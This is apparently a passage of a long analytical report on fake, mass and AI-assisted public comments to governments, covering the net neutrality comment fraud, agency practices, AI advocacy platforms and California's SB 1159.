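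The accounts that platforms remove weren't necessarily of much use to their operators. OpenAI found that some AI-generated posts received tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch received almost none. The popularity of the account that posted them seemed to matter more than the use of AI. According to Meta, after it removed the Iranian network aimed at the US, the operators returned with simpler accounts that did little except comment. Enforcement seems to have made that operation less effective, although it didn't end it.

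### Mistakes against genuine users

Platforms publish much less about the real people they remove. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* put errors at about one in ten pieces of content removed, and less than one in 1,000 pieces produced. People produced hundreds of billions of pieces that quarter, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). If the total was 200 billion, the second rate would allow for up to 200 million errors. The error rate stayed steady in the following quarter, apart from a brief period when a bug more than doubled the number of wrongful removals.

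Those rates cover content, not accounts. A mistake about an account usually harms its owner more, because they can lose years of photographs, contacts and customers. Meta (2026), reporting under the European Union's code on disinformation, said that it acted against 692 million fake Facebook accounts in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth. Over the same period, its estimate of the fake share of daily active users rose from 4% to 5%, despite the extra removals.

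If one in 1,000 of those 1.8 billion actions had hit a real person, about 1.8 million people would have been affected in six months. That rate is only an illustration, because the counts don't show how many actions were mistakes. Still, most of the risk to genuine users probably comes from routine removal. The twelve covert networks in the August 2026 report had about 1,700 accounts between them, and specialists investigated them. Routine removal works on a vastly larger scale and must rely far more on automated judgments about whether an account looks genuine.

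Some wrongful removals may be caused deliberately. The Chinese "cyber special operations" that OpenAI described involved at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, and used abusive reporting against dissidents' social media accounts. A platform that acts on such reports without checking them could silence a real person because of complaints from fake accounts. Meta's rules forbid this abuse of its reporting system, but to enforce them the company must spot the campaign before it acts on the complaints.

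Outside review of such decisions is only beginning. According to Meta, the Oversight Board, which the company set up to review its moderation decisions, has for the first time agreed to examine its approach to disabling accounts. Unlike its rulings on individual posts, the Board's recommendations aren't binding on Meta. Meta reports that it has committed to implementing 80% of the 326 recommendations it had answered by the end of 2025, or to exploring whether it could, which is a much weaker commitment.

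## What did floods of public comments show before chatbots?

US agencies can discard suspicious comments less freely than platforms can remove accounts they judge fake, because the law lets any interested person comment and requires agencies to consider what they receive. Years before ChatGPT, agencies were handling millions of copied and fake comments, which they sorted mainly by wording.

### What an agency owes to commenters

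Notice and comment comes from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which entitles interested persons to submit "written data, views, or arguments" and requires the agency to publish a short statement of the final rule's basis and purpose. In *Perez v. Mortg. Bankers Ass'n* (2015), the Supreme Court said an agency must "consider and respond to significant comments". Levin (2025) points out in *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments* that the Act explicitly requires agencies only to consider comments. But courts have expected responses since the 1970s, reasoning that an agency that leaves important objections unanswered hasn't made a reasoned decision.

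An agency's duty is to answer the distinct points raised in comments, however many people raise each one. Suppose 40,000 people write that a housing rule would raise rents, and one engineer writes that its fire-safety table contains an error. The agency must answer both points, and the engineer's may be harder to deal with. Cultural Heritage Partners (2026), a law firm, advises would-be commenters that agencies need not give an argument more weight because many people made it, so form comments sent in bulk generally don't matter in later lawsuits. Unlike a vote, the comment period can be skipped if the agency finds good cause, for example because public comment would be impracticable, according to *Agencies Continue to Use Good Cause and Other Mechanisms* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

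The volume of comments can still matter. In Center for Progressive Reform's *Democracy, Rulemaking, and Outpourings of Comments*, the legal scholar Nina Mendelson accepts that rulemaking is not a referendum but notes that the Act mentions "views" alongside data and arguments. Many rules depend on value judgments. One disability rule raised the question of how much a nearby accessible bathroom matters to the dignity of wheelchair users, whose views on that are plainly relevant. A flood of letters can also alert officials to something they have missed. When the Department of Transportation considered on-off switches for airbags in the 1990s, many people wrote in with largely unfounded fears and asked to be free to turn the airbags off. The letters led the department to hold focus groups and decide on a public information campaign instead.

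Mendelson also argues that borrowed wording is no reason to dismiss a comment that conveys the sender's views, since companies pay professionals to draft their comments.

### Why people count comments anyway

Agencies often publish tallies of public comments, which campaigners, journalists and politicians use. In 2014 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) considered rules on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. American Commitment, a conservative group that opposed the rules, gathered nearly 800,000 of the almost 4 million comments and claimed a "landslide", according to BuzzFeed News' 2019 investigation, *The New Way To Hack Democracy*. The commissioners still adopted strong rules, by three votes to two.

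Officials cite comment totals when the totals help them. Brookings' *More than spam?* says an official from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told a congressional committee in 2011 that the agency had received over 800,000 comments supporting its clean air rules. About two-thirds came from organised campaigns. A large total also shows a campaign group's members that the group has influence, which may bring in donations whatever happens to the rule.

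Legislators have more reason than regulators to care how many people write to them, because those people can vote them out and because legislators don't have to answer arguments to justify a decision. In early 2017 Texas lawmakers received more than 17,000 letters in favour of subsidising private school tuition and homeschooling, and allegations soon followed that some of the supposed senders hadn't written them. A year later lawmakers in South Carolina received a wave of emails about the sale of an energy company. Gary Simrill, the majority leader in the state's House of Representatives, was puzzled to get a form letter from a close friend he had seen that week. He clicked reply, saw an email address he didn't recognise, and phoned the friend, who hadn't sent it. Simrill told BuzzFeed News that none of his Republican colleagues could find a constituent who had actually sent one. Afterwards,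 he said, he couldn't open such an email without wondering whether it was fake.

### Twenty-two million comments on net neutrality

The FCC moved to repeal its net neutrality rules in 2017 and took comments from 27 April to 30 August. Pew Research Center's *Public Comments to the Federal Communications Commission About Net Neutrality* analysed the 21.7 million that arrived electronically. Researchers scored the similarity of the texts from 0 to 1 and treated any that scored at least 0.95 as the same comment. By that measure, only 6% were unique. Seven texts accounted for 38% of the submissions. Six of the seven opposed net neutrality, but the most common one, submitted 2.8 million times, supported it.

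Many of the comments were clearly submitted automatically. On nine occasions the FCC received more than 75,000 comments in the same second. The largest batch, 475,482 comments at 2:57:15 p.m. on 19 July, consisted almost entirely of variations on a message from a pro-net-neutrality campaign site. But bulk submission doesn't prove fraud, since a campaign may collect real signatures for weeks and upload them together. The Pew researchers wrote that there was nothing inherently wrong with submitting comments in bulk, and that someone unconnected with a campaign could have copied its text.

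Some of the coverage missed the distinction. Fight for the Future, a group that had campaigned for net neutrality, complained in *The FCC sabotaged its own public comments process* (2017) that Pew's study conflated legitimate grassroots advocacy with malicious manipulation. The group had an obvious interest in defending the docket, but later figures lend its complaint some support.

Those figures came from the office of New York Attorney General Letitia James, which published its findings in May 2021. Arbel (2021) reported for the Associated Press, in *New York Attorney General*, that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments were fake. Three sources accounted for almost all of the fake comments.

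| Source | Fake comments | Position | Names used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms working for the broadband industry's campaign | More than 8.5 million | Against net neutrality | Real people's, without their consent |
| A 19-year-old college student in California | More than 7.7 million | For net neutrality | Made up by software |
| Never identified | More than 1.6 million | For net neutrality | Fake, many with addresses outside the US |

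The fake comments for net neutrality therefore slightly outnumbered those against it. Without the fakes, over 4 million comments remain, but Pew had found only about 1.3 million unique ones. Even if every unique comment was genuine, well over 2 million of the remaining comments must have repeated a shared text. Discarding all the duplicates would have excluded most of the people who really took part.

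### How the firms got the names

Broadband for America, a coalition of internet providers and trade groups, spent $4.2 million on the campaign, or about 50 cents for each fake comment. The campaign's comments made up nearly 40% of the docket. Internal documents showed that the coalition aimed to give the FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal.

The campaign hired six lead generators, firms that collect people's contact details and sell them. They were supposed to offer prizes such as gift cards to persuade people to comment. Instead, they took names they already had and falsely reported that the people had agreed, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021). One advertising company reported that it had recruited more than 1.5 million people, none of whom had signed up. The company had copied about 1.4 million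 names from a stolen database posted online in 2016 and reused most of the others from comments in an earlier FCC proceeding, according to BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A “Secret Campaign”*.

BuzzFeed's reporters had found much of this two years earlier. The FCC had let campaigns upload comments in bulk through a file-sharing service, which recorded who sent each file. In one group of 1.9 million comments from Media Bridge, a political consultancy, 94% of the email addresses appeared in the stolen database. Media Bridge denied any fraud and argued that a high match was a sign of validity, because most Americans' details have leaked somewhere. But in that case other campaigns' lists should have matched about as well, and no other major uploader's comments overlapped with the database by more than half. Media Bridge's list also included a Luke Skywalker of Marietta, Georgia, and a woman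 who had died more than a year before the comment in her name was submitted.

Three lead generators, Fluent, Opt-Intelligence and React2Media, agreed to pay more than $4.4 million and change their practices. Route Fifty's *3 Companies Settle Over Millions of Fake Comments* (2021) put their combined output at over 5.3 million fake comments, which works out to about 83 cents each. In 2023, three more firms, LCX, Lead ID and Ifficient, agreed to pay $615,000 (Insurance Journal, 2023). James's office criticised the organisers of the broadband campaign for ignoring warning signs and hiding the industry's part in it. But it found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud, and concluded that they had not broken New York law.

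### What the fakes changed

The FCC repealed the rules in December 2017 by a three-to-two vote. Because the law requires answers to arguments and the commissioners voted along party lines, the fake comments probably made little difference to the result, but they did much to discredit the record. Jessica Rosenworcel, a commissioner who had voted against the repeal, wrote in a 2018 FCC statement that as many as 9.5 million people had their identities stolen. Pai replied that nearly eight million comments from throwaway email addresses, and half a million from Russian ones, had supported Rosenworcel's side, Fortune (2018) reported. Both identified real problems in the docket, but neither could say what the genuine commenters wanted.

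The data scientist Jeff Kao grouped similar comments and identified 1.3 million that software had produced from one template. He estimated that 99.7% of the comments that looked neither duplicated nor prewritten favoured keeping net neutrality. This estimate is a better guide to opinion than the raw totals, but it leaves out everyone who sincerely signed a form letter, and people who write their own comments tend to feel strongly.

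In 2020 federal judge Lorna Schofield ordered the FCC to release data about the comments. She wrote that if a "fraudulent facsimile" drowns out genuine comment, the process "has failed" (Common Dreams, 2020). An agency could answer every argument in the docket and still deserve that criticism, because the public would have no reason to trust the process.

### Mass, computer-generated and falsely attributed comments

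The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that recommends improvements to how agencies work, commissioned a report on the problem from Steven Balla and colleagues. *Mass, Computer-Generated, and Fraudulent Comments* (2021) distinguished the three kinds of comments named in its title, which were mixed together in the net neutrality docket.

- Mass comments are far more numerous than an agency would usually receive. The report concentrates on mass comment campaigns, in which an organisation gets many people to submit identical or nearly identical text.
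- Computer-generated comments come from software instead of a human writer.
- Falsely attributed comments carry the name of someone who did not submit them.

Of the three labels, only false attribution involves a lie about a person. In the terms of the five questions about authenticity, it concerns endorsement. The mass-campaign label concerns numbers, because it means that many people sent similar text, though each of them may have meant it. The computer-generated label concerns where the wording came from. A comment can fall under all three. The 1.3 million comments that Kao found, for example, were written by software and sent in the names of people who hadn't agreed. The tenant in case A sent a partly computer-generated comment, but it wasn't falsely attributed.

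The definition of false attribution fits the broadband campaign, which used real people's names, better than the student's 7.7 million comments, whose invented commenters could not withhold consent. Still, the student's comments also misled the FCC about whether a person held the view, so it makes sense to group them with false attribution. The categories don't include hidden sponsorship. If the lead generators had honestly signed up 8.5 million willing people, the docket would have contained a mass comment campaign with an undisclosed sponsor, and none of the three labels would have covered the failure to disclose.

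ACUS adopted recommendations the same month. Next TV's *FCC Gets Federal Direction on Handling Bogus, Mass Comments* reported that ACUS advised agencies to "welcome" an identical mass comment as a single filing with many signatures, and to consider other ways of displaying comments online. The Regulatory Review's *Improving the Management of Public Comments in a Digital Age* (2021) adds that ACUS suggested tools such as reCAPTCHA, which tests whether a human is filling in a form, and software that removes duplicates. ACUS also encouraged agencies to explain how they handle suspect comments and what kinds of comment help them most.

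Advocacy groups worried that officials would treat all three categories as a nuisance. Free Press, a media and internet policy group, said agencies must not treat genuine public comments like fraudulent ones. It welcomed the attempt in ACUS's latest draft to distinguish real comments from fake ones, but feared the proposal might still "denigrate" mass comments. Others have proposed stopping interest groups from submitting comments in bulk through the FCC's software interface, but Good Authority noted that supporters of net neutrality had used it too.

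The federal government later built its practice on the same categories. Richard Revesz, who ran the White House office that reviews regulations under President Biden, described a different response to each. For mass comments, agencies got a tool that finds duplicates, which one agency used to reduce 300,000 comments to 30,000 distinct ones. For computer-generated comments, the government's comment website ran reCAPTCHA, and Revesz accepted that newcomers might reasonably use AI for drafting. For falsely attributed comments, an informal working group shared tips. This last category, the only one that always involves deception, had the weakest tools, probably because it is the hardest to detect, since reCAPTCHA can stop a script but not a person who types in a stranger's name.

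### How the EPA answers campaigns

Balla and colleagues had also studied what agencies do with mass comments that they take to be genuine. A co-author summarised the research in *Are Agencies Responsive To Mass Comment Campaigns?* (GW Regulatory Studies Center, 2019). The study compared 720 mass comment campaigns with 417 comments that companies and organisations had submitted for themselves, all on 21 rules that the EPA proposed between 2012 and 2016. Campaigns averaged 10,487 submissions, but half had 408 or fewer.

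The team read the EPA's replies to comments, then compared what commenters had asked for with how each rule changed. They checked five features: who the rule regulated, which substances it covered, its intended outcomes, its deadlines, and its monitoring and reporting standards.

| | Mass comment campaigns | Organisations' own comments |
|---|---|---|
| Share that the EPA acknowledged | 81% | 79% |
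| Average number of references in the EPA's replies | 3 | 14 |
| Match between requested and actual changes | 26% | 42% |

The EPA acknowledged campaigns as reliably as it did organisations, but engaged with them much less. Some of the gap reflects length, since the EPA referred to longer letters more often. A typical campaign letter ran to 223 words, while one consumer group's comment filled 16 pages with data and analysis. The law would lead one to expect more references to longer comments, since they usually raise more points.

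The figures for matching changes are weaker evidence, because a match between a request and the final rule doesn't show that the request caused the change. Regulated companies tended to ask for later deadlines or lighter requirements, which an agency can grant in part, while campaigns by supporters of regulation mostly demanded stricter rules. *Policy Influence*, a chapter reviewing research on public pressure campaigns, notes that scholars have studied the quality of public input more than its impact.

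In Brookings' data, 57 of the 359 rules that the EPA proposed between 2007 and 2014 attracted at least one comment campaign, and 57% of the campaigns asked the agency to finish the rule as proposed. Such a campaign can get everything it asked for without having influenced the rule. Advocacy groups sponsored about three and a half times as many campaigns as industry did, and their campaigns were on average more than twice as large. Industry groups lobby the EPA directly far more often, so advocacy groups' form letters may partly offset that advantage.

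The EPA can take these letter campaigns seriously without being overwhelmed because it groups matching letters, using the kind of software that detects plagiarism. It then posts one "representative comment" online and lists how many submissions it represents. An official can read the letter once and learn that it was submitted in the names of, say, 14,000 people, but the software doesn't check whether all of them know that.

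### Fraudulent signatures on a British petition

Petitions are a simpler case, because everyone signs the same text and only the signatures can be false. In the British Parliament's online system, a petition with 10,000 signatures gets a government response, and one with 100,000 qualifies for a debate. After the June 2016 vote to leave the European Union, a petition for a second referendum quickly passed 3 million signatures. Graham Cluley's *Automated bots bombard EU referendum petition with fake signatures* reports that users of the message board 4chan boasted of signing it with automated scripts, and that thousands of signatures supposedly came from Vatican City and Antarctica.

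Parliament's Petitions Committee had about 77,000 signatures removed as fraudulent from a petition for a second EU referendum. That was under 3% of the total at the time, far too few to affect whether the petition qualified for a debate. The committee stressed that nobody had hacked the site, according to Silicon Republic's *77,000 fake signatures removed from Brexit referendum petition*. The pranksters had used the petition form. Staff rejected a separate petition for tougher checks because it was unclear what it asked the government to do. They also pointed out in the rejection notice, UK Parliament's *An authenticity check on people supporting petition for 2nd EU referendum*, that "certain checks" were already in place.

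One of them was an email check. The site sent each signer a link and counted the signature only when someone clicked it. This catches made-up addresses and gives real people some protection, because a stranger whose address is used gets a message asking for confirmation. But clicking a link only proves control of an inbox. One person with fifty inboxes can sign fifty times, a script can open disposable accounts and click the links, and someone abroad can enter a British postcode. The check also doesn't verify that the name on the form belongs to the owner of the inbox. The false letter to Simrill would have passed if its sender controlled the unfamiliar address.

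Even so, such a check would have made the broadband campaign's fraud much harder. The FCC's form was supposed to verify email addresses, but Pew could confirm that this had happened for only 3% of comments. More than 7,500 comments gave the address example@example.com. Suppose the FCC had required people to click a link in an email before it accepted any comment, including bulk uploads. Many of the 1.4 million people in the stolen database would have received a confusing message about internet regulation, and some would have complained long before the vote.

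### What identical wording could tell officials

Nearly everyone who analyzed these floods started with the text. The EPA's software matched letters, Pew scored their similarity, and Kao clustered them. The Technology Policy Institute's *Public Comments in the World of Massively Multiplayer Regulatory Proceedings* (2020) showed that 25 phrases were enough to identify 90% of a sample of the net neutrality comments as form letters.

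Sorting comments by wording works well for an agency's legal duty, which is to find each distinct argument and answer it once. It also shows that a campaign exists, and often which organisation wrote the text. It can't show whether the people named agreed to send the comment, because an honest campaign and a fraudulent one on the same side may use the same letter, and a stolen name on it looks like any other. Evidence about consent came only from upload records, a leaked database, the Attorney General's subpoenas and Simrill's phone call.

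Matching text also served as a rough alarm. An official who saw 90,000 identical comments arrive in one second knew to be careful with the total, even without knowing whether the names were genuine. Varying the wording would have weakened that alarm, and campaigners were already trying it in 2017. On 24 May the FCC received 86,237 comments in a single second, no two of them exactly alike. They still followed a pattern researchers could spot, because the software only swapped phrases within a fixed structure. The template that Kao found often produced comments calling President Obama's order "a exploitation of the open Internet". A program that could write each letter from scratch, as language models can, wouldn't produce that repeated mistake or the shared structure. The agencies still had no routine way to ask whether the person named had agreed.

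## What have AI advocacy tools changed in public comment?

In 2025, the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in Southern California, received more than 20,000 emails opposing two proposed rules on gas heaters. Staff contacted 172 of the people named as senders to check that they had written. Only five replied, and three of those knew nothing about the emails sent in their names.

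The emails came through CiviClick, an AI advocacy platform. Such platforms are commercial software that recruits supporters and generates individually worded messages to officials in the supporters' names. A platform can get each person's approval before sending a letter, as in case B, or skip that step, as in case C.

### The campaign against the gas heater rules

According to Takemura, in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, the rules would have pushed manufacturers to sell more electric heat pumps, up to 90% of heater sales by 2036, and charged them $50 to $500 for each gas appliance. The district estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 premature deaths. In June 2025, its board voted seven to five to reject them and sent them back to a committee.

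Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick to organise opposition. He and CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, described the work in a sponsored Campaigns & Elections article, *How a David vs. Goliath Policy Fight in California*. Clevinger said the firm had contacted more than half a million people from its database, or about 25 for every message it produced. The district amended the rules partway through, so Klink's side had to collect messages again, and the second round brought in three times as many as the first. If the total was 20,000, the first round produced about 5,000 messages and the second about 15,000. Some people may have written in both rounds, so the emails could have come from as few as 15,000 people even if every one was genuine.

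Klink defends the campaign as ordinary outreach. In Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation, he said that district staff did a poor job of explaining the rules' cost, and that CiviClick informed people and made it easy for them to write to the board. He added that almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups opposed the rules. There was real opposition among the about 250 people who joined the board's meeting in person or online, and many of these opponents worried about the cost of new appliances.

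Some willing senders may still have misunderstood what they were opposing. In the sponsored article, Klink said that one of the rules covered air conditioners and that people replacing a gas appliance would be unable to buy another or would have to pay a tax on it. The rules actually covered furnaces and water heaters, and people could still have bought gas models, though manufacturers would probably have passed the fee on to them. If CiviClick's messages described the rules as Klink did, a resident could have sincerely approved an objection to something the district hadn't proposed.

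Klink, a partner at the lobbying firm California Strategies, didn't answer the Times's questions about who paid. The firm's clients include Sempra, the parent company of the Southern California Gas Company, which opposed the rules. That connection doesn't show that Sempra funded the emails, but board members reading them had no way to tell whether a company with money at stake was behind them.

### Did AI write the emails?

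Nobody has established that the campaign used AI. CiviClick calls itself "the first and best AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform" and advertises AI help with writing custom letters. In the sponsored article, Clevinger boasted of "personalized 1-to-1 messages" in place of form letters. But he later told both the Times and Canary Media, which published Takemura's report, that the firm hadn't used AI in this campaign. A Sierra Club adviser who had backed the rules said he was highly skeptical of that denial. Personalised letters don't require a language model, since campaigners in 2017 were already varying their text with simple software that swapped phrases.

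District staff noticed that one email thanked the agency's executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. They also noticed that several messages that appeared to be from different people came from a single CiviClick address. The mistaken thanks suggests that nobody read the email carefully before sending it, though both people and software make such mistakes. The shared address is weaker evidence, because a platform that sends letters for thousands of consenting people might well use one address for all of them.

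Claims about the emails grew stronger as the story spread. The district had found three people who denied writing. A Sierra Club press release said "several", and a coalition of Californian local governments wrote that "many" people had been unaware of the messages. The coalition also stated as fact that a consultant had used AI tools to generate the emails. Its letter appears in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026), an analysis of a bill that legislators introduced the day after the Times published its investigation.

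### What five replies can show

If the five people who replied were a random sample of everyone named on the emails, three out of five would suggest that 60% of the emails were false. But with so few replies, the 95% confidence interval (the range of true values reasonably compatible with the sample) runs from about 15% to 95%, or roughly 3,000 to 19,000 of the 20,000 emails.

A useful estimate would need far more replies. The standard formula for the sample size is

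n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²

where p is the true share and e is the margin of error. The value 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. Taking p as 0.5, the most demanding case, and e as 0.05 gives about 385 replies for a margin of five percentage points. Only about 3% of the people contacted replied, so at that rate the district would have had to contact more than 13,000 people.

Even 385 replies wouldn't give a reliable estimate of the false share if the people who answered differed from those who didn't. Of the 172 people, 167 didn't reply. If all 167 had sent their emails, the false share would be 3 out of 172, or under 2%, and if none had, it would be 170 out of 172, or 99%. People who discover that somebody has used their name have a strong reason to reply, which would push the observed share up. But someone who has never written to an air pollution agency might take its message for a scam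 and delete it. Others may have tapped a button in a text message months earlier and forgotten about it.

The results also depend on how staff chose the 172. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*, which puts the number at roughly 175, reports that the district examined language patterns and metadata before contacting a subset of the senders. If staff picked the emails that looked most suspicious, the results would overstate the problem. A Sierra Club campaigner separately reached four people on the list, and all four said they hadn't sent anything. He wasn't a neutral investigator, and four people are too few to narrow the estimate much.

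The denials still matter because even one true denial means somebody submitted a comment in a resident's name without permission. The number of such cases affects only how serious the fraud was. The district said it could not draw a definitive conclusion about the whole batch, which is fair given its data.

### Did the emails change the vote?

Agency insiders told the Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board, which usually receives only a handful of comments on an agenda item. Klink said that CiviClick's work "made the ultimate difference", but he was speaking in an advertisement for CiviClick. The board also faced legal pressure. The US attorney in Los Angeles had warned that he would challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances in court, and a federal appeals court had already struck down Berkeley's ban on gas in new buildings. The board voted seven to five, so one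 changed vote would have produced a tie, and any of these pressures could have been decisive.

The number of emails probably matters more to this board than to a federal agency, because most board members are local politicians, such as county supervisors, who need voters to re-elect them. CiviClick understood this and, according to Klink, found voters in the board members' constituencies.

### Denials in the Bay Area and North Carolina

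The San Francisco Bay Area's regional air district board received emails against proposed pollution rules through Speak4, a platform that advertises AI features. Takemura reported that ten people named as senders told the San Francisco Chronicle they hadn't sent the emails. One of them, Anthony Clewis of San Pablo, said, "This was forged. I never wrote the letter," according to Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign*. Ten denials are stronger evidence of false attribution than the three in Southern California, but they don't show what share of the emails was false.

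In a separate statement, the Sierra Club (2026), which was campaigning for the rules, identified the Bay Area organiser as the Common Sense Coalition, an industry association backed by the Bay Area Council. The council's members include Chevron, Phillips 66 and the Western States Petroleum Association, but membership doesn't show that a particular company knew how the coalition was collecting messages.

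In 2025, two county commissioners in North Carolina replied to emails sent through CiviClick in support of a gas pipeline. The constituents they wrote to said they hadn't sent the messages and didn't know what the commissioners were talking about. Like Gary Simrill, the South Carolina legislator who phoned a friend about a form letter, the commissioners discovered the problem only because they contacted the supposed senders instead of just filing or counting the messages.

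Campaigners asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate the Southern California emails for fraud. Takemura reported in March 2026 that no formal investigation had begun. Twenty-two state and local elected officials also wrote to Bonta and four district attorneys, asking who had paid for both California campaigns, whose identities the campaigns had used and whether anyone had broken the law. Only an investigator who can demand records could answer those questions reliably, as the New York attorney general did in the net neutrality case.

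### One-sided help in Knoxville

In July 2026 Ashley Smith, of Knoxville, Tennessee, received a text message from Neighbors for Strong Communities, a group she had never heard of. It asked her to speak up for the licence-plate cameras that the company Flock supplies to police, and offered AI help with drafting an email to officials. Smith noticed that the tool would supply text only if she said she supported the cameras. She wrote her own email instead, complaining about the campaign (Sledge, 2026, *Facing Outraged Residents, Flock Got Help From Group That Uses AI*).

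Sledge reported no false signatures in Knoxville. A resident who accepted the draft, read it and sent it would meet the test of endorsement. Advocacy groups have always written form letters only for their own side, so the one-sidedness isn't new. But individually worded emails, unlike form letters, hide that their senders had a drafting service the other side lacked.

Smith's text message also gave residents little information about who was behind the campaign. The group's website describes Flock as a partner that contributed experience with public safety technology, but the group says it designed and ran the campaign independently. It had used similar tactics to support a merger between the media companies Paramount Skydance and Warner Bros. Discovery. Craig Aaron of Free Press, which opposes both the cameras and the merger, called the Flock campaign astroturf.

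The campaign didn't work, and in August the county commission voted to cancel its contract with Flock. One failure is weak evidence about such tools in general, but local officials may have more ways than a regional agency to check what residents want, because they meet those residents.

Objector, a British service, sells individuals help with opposing planning applications. It scans an application, ranks possible grounds for objection as high, medium or low impact, then writes objection letters and speeches to read to the planning committee. Hannah and Paul George, who live in Kent, built it after spending, by their estimate, hundreds of hours opposing plans to turn a nearby building into a mosque. A homeowner who uses Objector knows about the application, chooses to object and pays for the help, much as a wealthier neighbour might pay a planning consultant. Experts have warned that the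 volume of objections could bring the planning system to a halt, a risk that would exist even if every objector were sincere.

### Two problems that rarely appear together

| Campaign | Did named senders deny involvement? | Did AI write messages? |
|---|---|---|
| Southern California air rules | Yes, three of the five who replied | Unclear; CiviClick's chief executive denies it |
| Bay Area air rules | Yes, at least ten | Unclear; the platform advertises AI features |
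| North Carolina pipeline | Yes, the people two commissioners contacted | Unclear |
| Knoxville cameras | No reported denials | The group offered AI drafts to supporters |
| US tax rule on digital assets | No reported denials | Yes, some commenters said so |

In these cases, the evidence of false attribution comes from campaigns where nobody has proved that AI was used, and the clearest evidence of AI use comes from campaigns with no reported false attribution. Better evidence might change this pattern, because Speak4 or CiviClick may have used AI despite the denial and the gaps in the record, and nobody seems to have checked whether the people named on the tax comments sent them. Still, the pattern is a reason not to treat AI wording as a sign of fraud. A firm can misuse a stranger's name with a mailing list and a template, as the lead generators did in 2017.

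### What changed for the tax agency

The fullest official account of AI-assisted comments concerns the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which writes US federal tax regulations with the Treasury. In August 2023 it proposed a rule on reporting transactions in digital assets such as cryptocurrency, and the docket now shows 44,821 comments. GAO's *Tax Regulations* (2026) reported in July that some commenters said they had used AI to write their comments, while others complained that somebody had "spammed" the IRS with AI-written submissions that would drown out their own concerns.

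IRS officials told GAO that AI writes a different comment for each person, even when people are making the same point. Agencies can group form letters, as the EPA does, but when every letter is different, they have to read each one to find out whether it adds anything new. Interest groups supplied templates for comments on the IRS's proposed clean hydrogen rule, which drew 29,989 comments.

At two minutes per comment, an official would need almost 1,500 hours, or 37 weeks of full-time work, to read all 44,821. If software could group the comments ten to one, as it did for the agency that cut 300,000 comments to 30,000, the job would take less than four weeks. The agency has the same legal duty to answer each distinct point however the comments are worded, but finding those points takes more work when the wording varies more.

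The effect on the IRS so far has been moderate. Its duplicate-detection software, bought mainly for lawsuits, still found near-identical comments in the digital assets docket. The IRS has used it on only about five proposed regulations, partly because uploading the comments takes so long that staff sometimes find it quicker to read them. Officials said the large dockets hadn't substantially changed their timetable for either rule, because they had enough staff at the time. GAO is mostly concerned about larger floods of comments in the future.

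The IRS told GAO in January 2026 that it has no way to identify comments written with AI. In 2021, before most people had access to a chatbot, the Administrative Conference of the United States had advised agencies to flag computer-generated comments. GAO recommended that the IRS adopt a policy for identifying, documenting and dealing with mass comments, including AI-assisted ones. Treasury refused, saying that its existing guidelines reflected long experience with mass comments and were deliberately not prescriptive. GAO replied that the IRS manual contains no specific guidance on the subject.

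Treasury has a reasonable argument for flexibility, since a rigid procedure could lead staff to dismiss a valid point because it arrived in a suspicious-looking letter. IRS lawyers told GAO that the agency must consider and address unique comments whether or not AI generated them. But without a written policy, neither commenters nor campaigns deciding how to present their supporters can find out in advance how the IRS will count 5,000 differently worded versions of one argument.

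GAO also repeated the Conference's suggestion that agencies post one copy of identical comments with a count, which it thought could ease worries about spam. That works for the hydrogen templates but not for letters that AI has worded individually, unless the agency can first group them by meaning.

### Would officials notice?

In 2020, before ChatGPT was released, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent more than 30,000 advocacy emails to over 7,000 US state legislators. People had written some of the emails, and GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, had written the rest. The researchers assigned the two kinds at random and compared how often legislators replied. They found no detectable difference on three of the six policy issues. On the other three, legislators replied less often to the AI-written emails, by about two percentage points on average.

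A reply shows that an office thought a letter worth answering, but not that anybody believed it or changed a vote because of it, and some offices answer nearly everything. The experiment also used GPT-3, which wrote far less fluently than current models, so a repeat would be unlikely to find a larger gap. The result suggests that legislators' offices were already poor at filtering out AI text before AI advocacy platforms became common. The emails in Southern California aroused suspicion mainly because of their volume, the shared address and mistakes such as the note to Nastri, all of which a more careful campaign could avoid.

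### California's new law

California has gone furthest in legislating. Senator Christopher Cabaldon's bill, SB 1159, passed the Assembly 74 to 0 and the Senate 37 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026), and the governor approved it on 30 September 2026. Cabaldon told Planning Magazine that public engagement relies on "some friction, some effort" to show what people care about, and that AI could reduce that effort to zero.

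The final text of *SB 1159* (GovBuddy, 2026) specifies that an AI system is not a "person" or "member of the public" under the state's laws on public records, open meetings and rulemaking. It prohibits knowingly using AI to falsely represent that a human engaged with a government agency. It also protects people who use AI for their own engagement, including through assistive technology, if the volume and frequency are reasonably consistent with ordinary participation.

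This protection wasn't in the bill when the Assembly's privacy committee considered it in June. The committee's analysis noted that AI helps people who face barriers to participation, such as those with disabilities, and proposed separating these uses from fraud. The amended law protects the tenant in case A. The firm in case D would break the law if it used AI to submit comments from its 200 invented personas to a California agency.

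The ban applies only to people who use AI. An association that puts real people's names on letters they haven't approved, as in case C, breaks the new rule if it used a language model but not if its staff used a template. If Clevinger's denial is true, the law wouldn't have covered the false emails in the case that inspired it. Other laws, such as those on identity theft, might cover them. A ban on submitting comments in somebody's name without permission would have covered both methods. The section containing the ban sets no penalty of its own.

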